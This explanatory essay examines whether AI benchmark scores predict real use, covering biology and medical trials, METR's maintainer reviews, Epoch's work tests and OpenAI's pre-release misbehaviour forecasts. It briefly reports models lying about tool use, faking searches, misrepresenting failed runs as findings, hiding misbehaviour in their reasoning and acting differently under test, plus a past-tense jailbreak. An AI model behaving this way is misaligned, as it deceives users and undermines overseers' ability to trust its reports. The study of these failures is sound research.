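SWE-bench Verified had an unusually thorough review before its release. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, looked at what benchmark designers normally do. They searched the proceedings of leading conferences, narrowed 46,114 articles to 445 that introduced benchmarks for language models, and had 29 experts answer a fixed list of questions about each.

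| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark was meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Offered some evidence or argument that it measured that | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |

The 53.4 percent is generous because the reviewers accepted a designer's argument that the tasks resembled real ones. Such an argument supports content validity, but it is much weaker evidence than a comparison of scores with a later outcome. Almost half of the definitions that designers gave were of contested concepts. This problem was common in tests of alignment, which used terms such as "harmlessness".

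The percentages in Bean and colleagues' review are approximate, because two reviewers who read the same article agreed only moderately. The review also covered only conference papers, so its figures may not apply to the many tests that developers run before a release but never present at a conference.

### Do tests of the same thing agree?

Without a criterion, researchers can still check whether tests meant to measure the same thing give similar results. Psychologists call this agreement convergent validity. They also expect tests of different things to agree less, which they call discriminant validity.

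Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied both ideas to 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 17 of capability and 39 of safety. They dropped eight benchmarks, four because the best models barely outscored the middling ones and four because of formatting problems. Then they compared how the other 48 ranked the models.

Capability tests with the same label ranked the models in similar ways, but safety tests often did not. Among tests of bias, of refusing harmful requests and of detecting unsafe content, many pairs gave unrelated or reversed rankings. A good result on one such test is therefore little reason to expect a good result on another.

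The capability tests had a different weakness, which is that those labeled "knowledge" and "reasoning" may not measure separate abilities. Scores on the two kinds of test agreed about as well as scores on different reasoning tests did.

Scores on BBQ, a widely used test of bias, can mislead because they also depend on how well a model reasons. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks which of them is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. When models were ranked by accuracy on BBQ, the average correlation with their rankings on reasoning tests was 0.15 higher than with their rankings on other bias tests (95 percent interval 0.07 to 0.23). BBQ accuracy is often the only measure of bias that companies report with a new model, and it could improve simply because the model reads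 more carefully.

Whether two benchmarks used another AI model as the judge was a better predictor of their agreement than whether they were described as measuring the same concept.

Some safety tests behaved as their designers intended. Tests of over-refusal, which check whether models turn down harmless requests, ranked models in roughly the reverse order of tests that reward refusing harmful ones. Even good tests of bias can agree only weakly with each other, because "bias" may cover several largely unrelated things.

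Strong agreement between two proxy measurements doesn't prove that either is accurate. If two ultrasound formulas both relied mainly on the size of the abdomen, they would agree closely even when the baby's fat made both wrong, and researchers who compared the formulas without weighing the baby would miss the error. Desai and colleagues could compare AI benchmarks only with one another because, they say, few if any have been validated.

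### Do scores predict anything outside the test?

In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) checked whether scores on four well-known tests of common sense, meaning everyday knowledge about objects, events and people, predicted results on eight other tasks. These tasks included working out what someone falsely believes, recognising sarcasm and judging whether a sequence of physical events makes sense. They used 23 openly available models from six families.

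The scores predicted performance fairly well on two of the eight tasks, those about false beliefs and physical events. One common-sense test had a correlation of 0.88 with the false-belief task. The scores had no reliable positive relationship with several other tasks, and on one measure, models with better common-sense scores were worse at recognising what a speaker implies.

Larger models tend to be better at most things, so a score on a common-sense test could predict performance on an outside task even if the test doesn't measure common sense. To account for this, Gevers and Daelemans adjusted for model size, family and scores on three unrelated tests, and none of the correlations remained statistically significant. But with only 23 models and so many adjustments, the study could easily have missed a real effect.

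A second analysis was more favourable. The researchers fitted a prediction to five of the six model families and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each family. Model size and the unrelated tests alone predicted the false-belief results worse than guessing the average. Adding the common-sense scores allowed the prediction to explain 48 percent of the variation in those results, and raised the figure for the physical-events task from 4 to 45 percent. The common-sense tests seem to add some information beyond general ability, but for a much narrower range of tasks than the term "common sense" suggests.

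Correcting the tests did not make them better predictors. Corrected versions of all four already existed, and most ranked the models much as the originals did. One reworded version changed the rankings substantially, and its scores had a correlation of only 0.35 with scores on the false-belief task. Correcting an answer key is still worthwhile, but it doesn't show that the score predicts anything.

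The outside tasks were small sets of questions, with about 30 to 200 items each, and the models were older. So this study too compares tests with other tests, and it does not show how well the scores predict what happens when people use a current system.

### Ranking the strongest models

A benchmark can correlate strongly with ability across all models and still be poor at ranking the best few, because correlation tends to weaken when the range of ability is narrower. The same effect appears in the ultrasound studies, where the correlation was 0.96 in a group that included very premature babies and 0.78 in a group born at term.

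Suppose that a score equals a model's true ability plus an unrelated error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The correlation between score and ability is then

r = s / √(s² + 5²)

where s is the standard deviation of true ability in the group. Across weak and strong models together, s might be 20 points, which gives a correlation of 0.97. Among the few strongest it might be 3 points, and the correlation falls to 0.51. If two of these models really differ by 3 points, the test will put them in the right order only about two times in three. It would almost never misplace two models that were 20 points apart.

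Comparing two models cancels out errors that affect both equally, such as a task nobody can pass, but not errors that differ between them, such as memorised answers or tools that suit one model better. The strongest models may also get similar scores because they solve nearly everything in the test.

Gevers and Daelemans found that the best models on a common-sense test were often not the best on an outside task. The two top-three lists usually shared at most about one model. On average, a model's two ranks differed by six places out of 23, compared with the seven to eight expected if the rankings were unrelated.

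*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 149 teams built AI agents for industrial maintenance. The organisers ranked teams on public tasks and later on hidden ones. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.69 for 20 teams in the planning part and −0.13 for 13 teams in the part where agents carried out the work. The second result is weak evidence because the interval runs from −0.64 to 0.45. The 20 planning teams had only eight different public scores between them, so the public ranking could not separate many of them.

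### What benchmarks are good for

A flawed test can still show a developer whether models have improved a great deal, even if it cannot rank the best two. Scores on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. Even if every broken task had gone from failure to success, that would explain only about 30 of the 57 points. The test therefore recorded a large advance despite its faults, though memorisation might account for part of it. OpenAI also says that SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress when it was new.

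Benchmarks are also cheap enough to run often, as Gevers and Daelemans acknowledge, and different people can repeat them on the same tasks. Desai and colleagues needed roughly 1,050 hours on high-end chips to produce all their scores. It is therefore practical to test every version of a model with benchmarks, but not with a trial involving hundreds of people. Benchmarks may also support a narrow claim well. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, generally valid for school arithmetic, although contamination has probably raised its scores. They have more doubts about using it as a test of logical reasoning.

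Auditing has become easier too. OpenAI used AI agents to inspect the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, run their tests and look for faults, which would once have been too expensive at that scale. Such audits can make the score a better measure of the capability, but they do not provide a measure of what happens after release to check the score against.

Bengio and colleagues call the difference between a system's test results and its behaviour in use an "evaluation gap". They report that many benchmarks do not measure the capability they are meant to, and that even an accurate score does not reliably predict what a system will do after release. Testers also cannot foresee everything users will try. For example, researchers got around some models' safety training by putting harmful requests in the past tense. A model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

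A benchmark can miss a change that matters to users. In an experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers trained language models to sound warmer and more empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed much the same.

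## Do high test scores carry over to real work?

To learn whether a high score means that people will get more done, researchers have to let people use the system, or give its work to someone who would have to rely on it. Several groups have done this with recent models. The expected advantage mostly disappeared in some studies, while a good part of it remained in others.

### Two studies of biology novices

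Before releasing a model, developers try to judge how much it could help an untrained person do dangerous biology. Two studies measured this help directly and got very different results. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) set questions and programming tasks that people could do entirely on a computer (*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*).

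In both studies, some novices could use several leading language models and the internet, while others had only the internet. Both studies offered much the same models, such as OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

| | Computer tasks | Laboratory tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 57 | 153 |
| Time | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | 39 sessions of four hours over eight weeks |
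| Main outcome | Accuracy across eight benchmarks | Finishing a sequence of three tasks |
| With models | Over 17% | 4 of 77 (5.2%) |
| Without models | About 5% | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Ratio (95% interval) | Odds ratio 4.16 (2.63–6.87) | Risk ratio 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If 5 percent of answers are right without a model, an odds ratio of 4.16 brings that to about 18 percent, and the ends of the interval correspond to 12 and 27 percent. Accuracy therefore rose about three and a half times, although the paper's abstract gives the increase as 4.16 times.

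That is a large gain, but it depends on few people, which makes it harder to generalise. Ten participants without a science background did all the work on six of the eight benchmarks, alternating between tasks with and without models, which keeps differences in ability from distorting the comparison. The other 47 had programming experience, and most did a single task, either with or without models.

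Novices with language models scored higher than novices without them on seven of the eight benchmarks. Experts had also taken four of the benchmarks, with 15 to 30 minutes per question and no language models, and the novices with models beat them on three. Novices did worse with models only on a long design problem, scoring 53 percent with them and 58 percent without. Everyone had received the key research paper for that problem, which left less for a model to find.

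### What nine completions can show

In the laboratory trial, only nine of 153 people finished the main sequence. The interval for the risk ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so access to models could have cut the chance of finishing by three-quarters or multiplied it by more than two and a half. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that 19 percent would finish without models and 40 percent with them. That increase, slightly more than a doubling, is inside the interval, so the trial can't rule out the relative effect they designed it to detect. The Big Baby trial similarly had too few cases of shoulder dystocia.

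With four completions among 77 people, the true completion rate for such novices with those models is unlikely to be above about 13 percent. This helps in estimating how many beginners could get through the whole sequence in eight weeks, but it gives very little information about how much the models added.

Tasks that more people completed are a better guide to what the models added. In the cell culture task, 53 of the 77 people with models succeeded, compared with 42 of the 76 without. Among participants who attended nearly every session, 80 percent of those with models succeeded, compared with 63 percent of those without. Hong and colleagues tested only for an improvement. On that test, the difference among all participants narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the difference among those who attended nearly every session passed it.

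The cell culture result corresponds to an odds ratio of about 1.8, with a rough interval from 0.9 to 3.5. The 4.16 from the computer study is outside that range. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the gap suggests that the models helped less in the laboratory and that the small number of completions doesn't fully explain the weaker result there.

Participants with models also got further through the tasks, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. That count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a group that is ahead at one step will usually be ahead at the next. A combined analysis of all the tasks estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues added this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so its result is better treated as suggestive,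 not as a test.

Refusals are unlikely to explain the difference between the studies. The models in the laboratory trial ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. In the computer study, about 90 percent of the novices who had models showed no sign of trouble getting past the safeguards.

The hands-on nature of the work is a better explanation. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful source, ahead of any single language model, which makes sense if beginners need to see how somebody handles the equipment. The benchmarks that had made experts worry about these models consist of written questions, many in technical language that a beginner would not use. The models also often gave wrong answers in one task, and the participants who used them asked for materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

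### Lost between the model and the user

Hands-on work can't be the whole explanation, because people using the models also scored lower than the models alone on tests done entirely on a computer. On a molecular biology test in the computer study, the models alone scored 49 percent and novices using them scored 25 percent. On LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, the scores were 61 and 42 percent.

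Novices may not recognise a good answer when they get one. Those who had models and said they were completely certain were right only about 45 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for equally certain people without models. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, which suggests that some people rejected correct answers from the models.

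Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, gave the opposite result. Novices with models scored 28 percent, and the best model alone scored 21 percent. Some participants had found questions from the test posted in full online, which may have helped them.

The clearest case of performance being lost between model and user comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave members of the public medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. They randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or any source they liked.

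| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than people who used whatever source they liked. A developer who looked only at the first row would have expected the models to help greatly, at least in working out what was wrong.

According to Nature Asia's (2026) summary of the trial, the researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that people often gave the model incomplete or wrong information, and that the model sometimes gave misleading or wrong information back. The model had the whole scenario when the researchers tested it alone, but in a conversation it had only what the person mentioned.

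Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients, and these did not predict the failures either. This casts doubt on the common practice of testing with simulated people. Both the airline test and Anthropic's test of influence campaigns used them because testing with real people is slow and expensive. A simulated patient may describe its symptoms more completely than a worried person would.

The trial was also artificial, since the participants worked from written scenarios, not their own symptoms. A person who is ill knows things that no scenario mentions, but may be too frightened or unwell to explain them clearly. It isn't obvious which way this would change the result.

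In the laboratory trial, heavy users of the models were not clearly more successful at cell culture than light users. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that more access simply brings more success, but the evidence is weak because people who are struggling may ask more questions. Forty percent of the people with models never uploaded a picture, although that might have been the easiest way to show what had gone wrong. The participants had four hours of training in using language models before the trial, and more experienced users might have benefited more.

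Helping someone complete a task is also different from giving them a lasting skill. Mondal and Bhardwaj note that systems that help students finish an exercise often fail to improve what the students remember or can apply elsewhere. They propose measuring what people can do without the system after they have used it. That could be the main result for a teacher, but someone assessing a weapons risk needs to know how much the system helps during the task.

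### When a person does the grading

In programming, a high score can mislead even when no user is involved, because passing an automated test is easier than satisfying the software's maintainers, who decide which proposed changes to merge. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, measured the difference in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). "PRs" are pull requests, or proposed changes to a program.

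Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 changes that AI models had written for tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the programming test that OpenAI had stopped using the month before. Of these, 265 had passed the automated tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each change, and they approved only 68 percent of the human-written ones.

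That 68 percent shows how much maintainers' judgments vary. METR adjusted for this by dividing each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes maintainers accepted 34 percent of the time gets an adjusted rate of 50 percent. After this adjustment, the merge rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the automated pass rate. METR's figures imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58 percent of tasks, while maintainers would have merged its work on about 23 percent, or 33 percent after the adjustment.

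The 68 percent is uncertain because it comes from only 47 human changes. The true rate could be from about 55 to 81 percent, which would make the gap 16 to 30 points. METR leaves this uncertainty out of its margin of error. Even a 16-point gap would matter to someone who reads a score of 60 percent as the share of real bugs a model can fix.

The maintainers rejected some changes because the code was untidy or ignored the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else in the program or did not fix the reported problem. A clearer instruction may be enough to fix untidy code, but a change that leaves the bug in place should never have passed the tests. GPT-5 had more trouble with code quality than the Anthropic models in the comparison.

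Automated tests can also miss security faults. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite research that found vulnerabilities in nearly 40 percent of the solutions from code generators with high test scores.

METR does not claim the models were incapable of acceptable work. Each model had one attempt, while a human developer would normally get comments and try again. The maintainers worked without some of their usual automated checks. METR also told them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the models.

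Tests can also reject good work. The maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes across 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid fix. With so few tasks, that result is compatible with a true rate as high as 19 percent, so it doesn't conflict with OpenAI's audit, which found faults in at least 16 percent of all the tasks.

### Do developers finish sooner?

A change that a maintainer would accept may still not save time, because somebody has to explain the task, read the result and correct it. In a randomised trial with models from early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers were slower when they used AI. This surprised METR and other experts, partly because the best models at the time could complete 40 to 52 percent of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified on their own. The maintainers' reviews make the slowdown a little less surprising, since many of those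 completed tasks would have needed more work.

The finding is now out of date. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a follow-up study suggests that newer models speed developers up materially. However, METR no longer considers its method reliable, because the developers had become too attached to AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks that they expected AI to speed up, since the trial might have made them do those tasks without it.

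Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI cuts five of them to 20 minutes and makes no difference to the rest, so the ten tasks take 400 minutes instead of 600, a saving of a third. If the developer withholds four of the five tasks that AI speeds up from the trial, the remaining six take 320 minutes instead of 360, and the measured saving falls to 11 percent.

Many developers now also run several AI agents at once. If two agents work on separate tasks during the same hour, the time recorded per task adds up to two hours, although the developer waited only one. Both problems make the measured benefit too small. The follow-up is therefore better evidence that AI saved these developers time than of how much time it saved.

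The held-back tasks are like the planned caesareans missing from the 2024 study of large newborns. In both cases, a prediction influenced what the researchers could observe.

### A tie on the index and a 17-point gap at work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared models' benchmark scores with how well they do the group's own work. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch's staff grade models on tasks from their own jobs, using the standards they expect of employees.

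Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an October test in which six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data centre research and research design. Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would get, one attempt at each task and no human help.

The two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65 percent of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not mean the models did 65 percent of the work. They may have met the easier requirements, and their work on every task would have gone back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

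A single mistake can spoil an otherwise competent piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot study of other AI models and set their output limit too low, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. Such a study might still earn credit on a checklist for its design, code and write-up, even though its conclusion was wrong.

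In November, Kelly Hong (2026) reported on newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index, but on the hand-graded work Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher than GPT-6.2 Astra, which again averaged 65 percent. None of the six models in this round met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached contractor level in analysing a data centre.

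The index had not matched the graded work in October either. It put GPT-6 Astra three points ahead of Fable 5.1, but the two did equally well on Epoch's tasks. Models have different strengths, which a single index can hide. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra led the overall index and set a record in mathematics, but scored 164 in software engineering, against 167 for Fable 5.1. An employer who mainly needs programming would get little help from the overall ranking.

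Epoch's own tasks are a narrow sample too. If the gap between two models typically varied by 20 points from task to task, an average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 6 points, and a 17-point gap would probably be real. If it varied by 40 points, the standard error would be about 12, and chance could explain the gap. Even a real gap might not apply to other kinds of work.

Another set of tasks produced a different order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and finance, though they judged it poor at software engineering. They chose fields where they expect advanced AI to be most valuable, while Epoch chose tasks that its employees do, so the two rankings can differ without either being wrong.

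Some of the models' weaknesses in the November tests were in judgment. In research tasks they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference is a problem for evaluators who save money by using a model to grade.

### Where the scores do carry over

Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task from its October tests because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Success on the test carried over to real work about as directly as it could, since the people who set the standard rely on the result.

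Dropping the task may also make Epoch's other results understate how much of its work AI can do. If the testers remove tasks once a model can do them, the remaining ones will always make models look far from ready. No model met the standard on any task, but that finding covers only the tasks that were left.

Both rounds of Epoch's tests suggest that a high benchmark score should better predict performance on a job the more the job resembles a well-specified task with a checkable answer. In October the leading models did best on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, and worst on open-ended ones, such as designing an experiment that would settle a question. Benchmarks consist mostly of clearly defined tasks because those are easier to mark.

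The biology results fit this pattern to some extent. Much of the models' strength on written questions carried over to novices answering written questions, even though the novices used the models imperfectly, but less of it carried over to work with equipment. In METR's comparison too, the level of the test scores did not carry over, but the direction of progress did, since maintainers would have merged more of the newer models' work than of the older models'. Improvement may have been about 10 points a year slower by the maintainers' standard than by the test scores, but that estimate is uncertain. When METR looked only at models that had been the best of their time, the difference fell to 4 points, with a standard error of 12.

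### How quickly the results age

Hadlock's 1985 formula still works because fetuses have hardly changed. But developers replace their AI models within months, and a trial with human participants can take longer than that to plan, run and publish. The laboratory trial in biology ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026. The medical trial, published in 2026, used three models from 2024: GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. The newest model in METR's comparison was Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

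The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents can complete real freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, well enough for a paying client. Human judges compare each result with a professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects when the index first appeared, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8 percent. The later agents also had better supporting software, so the models themselves may not account for all of the gain. The roughly sixfold rise shows that an early score can soon understate what AI agents can do. Even the later score doesn't show that AI can replace freelancers, because the agent still failed on more than four projects in five.

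A finding that AI models helped people is more likely to hold for later models than a finding that they didn't, as long as models keep improving and remain as easy to use. If models from mid-2025 helped novices with biology questions, current ones very probably do too, unless their safeguards have become much harder to get past. Those earlier models did not raise completion in the laboratory, but that is little reason to expect the same of current ones. Hong and colleagues say that their trial may not be suitable for estimating the worst case, because newer models specialised in biology make fewer errors and people are becoming better at using AI. Their trial measured what certain beginners did in the summer of 2025. A developer deciding about a new model would have to run the trial again, and might have to decide before it finished.

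## How well have forecasts made before release matched behaviour afterwards?

Hospitals can check an ultrasound estimate of fetal weight by weighing the baby at birth. To check a test of an AI model in the same way, a developer has to forecast a number before release and then measure the same number in real use. Published comparisons like this are rare. The closest is *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, 2026), which forecast how often a new model would misbehave and later counted how often it did.

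### Replaying old conversations

Developers often test for misbehaviour with prompts chosen to be difficult. These tests show how a model behaves under pressure, but not how often ordinary users will run into a problem. Similarly, a hospital could not learn the average birth weight by scanning only women suspected of carrying a large baby.

Williams and colleagues instead take a random sample of conversations that people had with the current model and cut each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model then writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. Another AI model, the grader, checks each reply against a fixed description of each kind of misbehaviour being tracked, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast. After release, the same grader checks the new model's replies to real users.

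The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. Its main test was of forecasts for GPT-5.4, which covered 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as harassment, sexual content and false claims to have finished a task. The researchers also reconstructed forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after those models were in use.

### Measuring the error as a ratio

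Misbehaviour rates vary far more than birth weights. For GPT-5.4 they ran from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000 replies, so an error of 5 per 100,000 would be trivial for one behaviour and enormous for another. Percentage errors are lopsided too, since a forecast can be too low by at most 100 percent but too high by any amount. Williams and colleagues therefore divide the larger rate by the smaller one:

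multiplicative error = max(r₁ / r₂, r₂ / r₁)

Here r₁ is the forecast and r₂ is the real rate. A perfect forecast has an error of 1. The forecast for harassment was 36.5 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 63.4, so the error is 63.4 / 36.5, or 1.7. A forecast of 110 would have been too high by the same factor and had the same error. To avoid dividing by zero when a behaviour never occurs, the researchers add half a case to each count and one reply to each total.

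The next table shows six of the 20 behaviours, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last column shows the error from assuming, without running a simulation, that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
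| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 | 3.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5 across all its forecasts, which seems low for rare events. For the 20 behaviours of GPT-5.4, however, the published rates give about the same median error, roughly 1.5, whether one uses the simulation or assumes no change.

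Across 60 pairs of forecast and real rates from three releases, the correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. As with the fetal estimates, a high correlation is easy to get when the values span a wide range. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 between simulated and real rates, and about 0.87 between the previous model's rates and the new model's. The correlation mostly reflects that some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others, which OpenAI already knew from the previous model.

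Before looking at the outcomes, the researchers registered the hypothesis that the simulation would beat the assumption of no change, but it did not. Their formal test scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed count, which gives common behaviours more weight. The simulation did better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. Its large success in predicting lies about tools did not make up for its failures in predicting fabricated facts and calculator hacking.

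In calculator hacking, a habit first seen in GPT-5.1, the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues showed in retrospect that an audit of simulated conversations would have found the habit before GPT-5.1's release. It is the only new kind of misbehaviour they know of in the releases they studied, so it is weak evidence of how many others an audit would catch. Their worst forecast was also for calculator hacking, which was 21 times more common in GPT-5.4 than the simulation had predicted.

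### Which forecasts came before the release?

OpenAI's researchers registered the forecasts in the table on 20 April 2026, when GPT-5.4 was already in use. They had registered an earlier set on 6 March, before the release, and then made the simulation more realistic. According to Williams and colleagues, nobody on the team looked at the real rates until 21 April. That protects the April forecasts from hindsight about the results, but a developer deciding on 5 March could not have used them.

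For nine behaviours, the researchers also compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts from past conversations. These tests do not directly give a real-world rate, so the researchers estimated one for each behaviour by fitting a line to the test scores and real rates of only three earlier models.

| Forecasts | Simulation closer than hard prompts | p-value | Simulation closer than no change | p-value |
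|---|---|---|---|---|
| March, before release | 7 of 9 | 0.13 | 11 of 20 | 0.64 |
| April, after the update | 8 of 9 | 0.006 | 12 of 20 | 0.20 |
| Final, after corrections | 6 of 9 | 0.047 | 11 of 20 | 0.66 |

The p-value is the probability of an average advantage at least this large if the two methods were equally good. The March forecasts did not convincingly beat either alternative. The final row shows the results after the researchers corrected two mistakes, which they had found after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections made the simulation look worse. The researchers report all three versions and say that the final row's result against hard prompts does not count as confirmation.

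### Getting the direction right

A developer may care less about the exact rate than about whether a problem will get worse. Assuming no change is useless for that, but the simulation usually predicted the direction correctly. Among nine kinds of disallowed content in three releases, 13 real rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction for 12 of them (92 percent), and the hard prompts did so for seven (54 percent). Across all tracked behaviours, including those with no hard-prompt test, the simulation predicted the right direction for 84 percent of the large changes.

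Its success probably comes partly from predicting the direction of change by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so that errors common to both cancelled out. The simulated rate for hate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000. Both figures were too low, but the actual rate also rose.

The gap between 92 and 54 percent somewhat exaggerates the simulation's advantage. Three of the hard prompts' six misses were for extremism, where no model failed any prompt and the researchers counted each tie as wrong. Without extremism, the simulation was right on nine of ten forecasts and the hard prompts on seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the hard prompts were right nine times and the simulation eight, so neither did much better than chance.

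Singling out the large changes is also a problem, because nobody knows before release which rates will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation gave a closer rate than the assumption of no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only 3 of the 9 others. The assumption of no change is bound to do badly on behaviours chosen because they changed. Sorting ultrasound scans by birth weight has the same flaw, because it also selects cases by an outcome that is unknown when the estimate is made.

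Sorting the comparisons by forecast is more useful. According to the published rates for disallowed content, the simulation predicted a change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 of the 27 comparisons. The direction was right in ten of those, and in seven the real change was also that large. A developer would have had good reason to take such a forecast seriously, though 12 cases from one company is a small sample.

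### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the simulation does not reproduce the conditions of real use. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues waited until GPT-5.4 was in use, then replayed real GPT-5.4 conversations with the same model. Any remaining difference from the real rate therefore came mainly from the simulated environment, while the difference between this replay and the original forecast came from the change in conversations.

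Suppose the forecast was 12 per 100,000, the replay gave 10 and the real rate was 30. The environment lowered the estimate by a factor of 3 (30 / 10), and the older conversations raised it by a factor of 1.2 (12 / 10). These errors partly cancel, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5 (30 / 12).

For GPT-5.4, the simulated environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect one, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Most of the error in a fetal weight estimate is likewise already present on the day of the scan. The GPT-5.4 result is encouraging for OpenAI because engineers can improve a simulation but cannot control what people will ask. The researchers suspect the main fault was that they generated replies differently from the way they are generated for real customers, and say they have since fixed this.

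Tools are harder to imitate because an AI agent that edits files and sends requests over a network may take hundreds of actions, each depending on what the last one changed. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another AI model simulate the tools' responses. In a test on coding work by OpenAI staff, a judge model compared simulated work with real work and mistook the simulated version for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. Giving the simulator a copy of the code, past tool responses, the original conversation and read-only access to network services raised that to 49.5 percent, where 50 percent would mean the judge did no better than chance.

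The simulation also stops after one reply. If a new model's style makes users push harder or ask for riskier things, a single reply will not show it. Simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement, but the researchers tried this only in preliminary experiments.

### How good is the scale?

A newborn's weight on the scale does not depend on the ultrasound formula, but in the OpenAI study the same grader produced both the forecast and the outcome. If it missed half of all lies in both, the two rates would still match, and both would be half the true rate. Checking a fetal weight estimate by scanning the newborn with the same machine would have the same weakness. OpenAI had validated its graders earlier, but it acknowledges in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that the grader for fabricated facts is less precise.

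For some behaviours, such as lying, the grader also has to read the model's written reasoning, because a false statement is a lie only if the model had reason to know it was false. This method works only while the reasoning stays honest and readable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model's reasoning is less likely to reveal misbehaviour than that of earlier models. If the trend continues, both the forecast and the count of misbehaviour after release could fall even if behaviour doesn't improve.

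The real rate is also less stable than a birth weight. For a typical behaviour, the rate varied more from week to week under the same model than from one model to the next. OpenAI was adjusting the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation.

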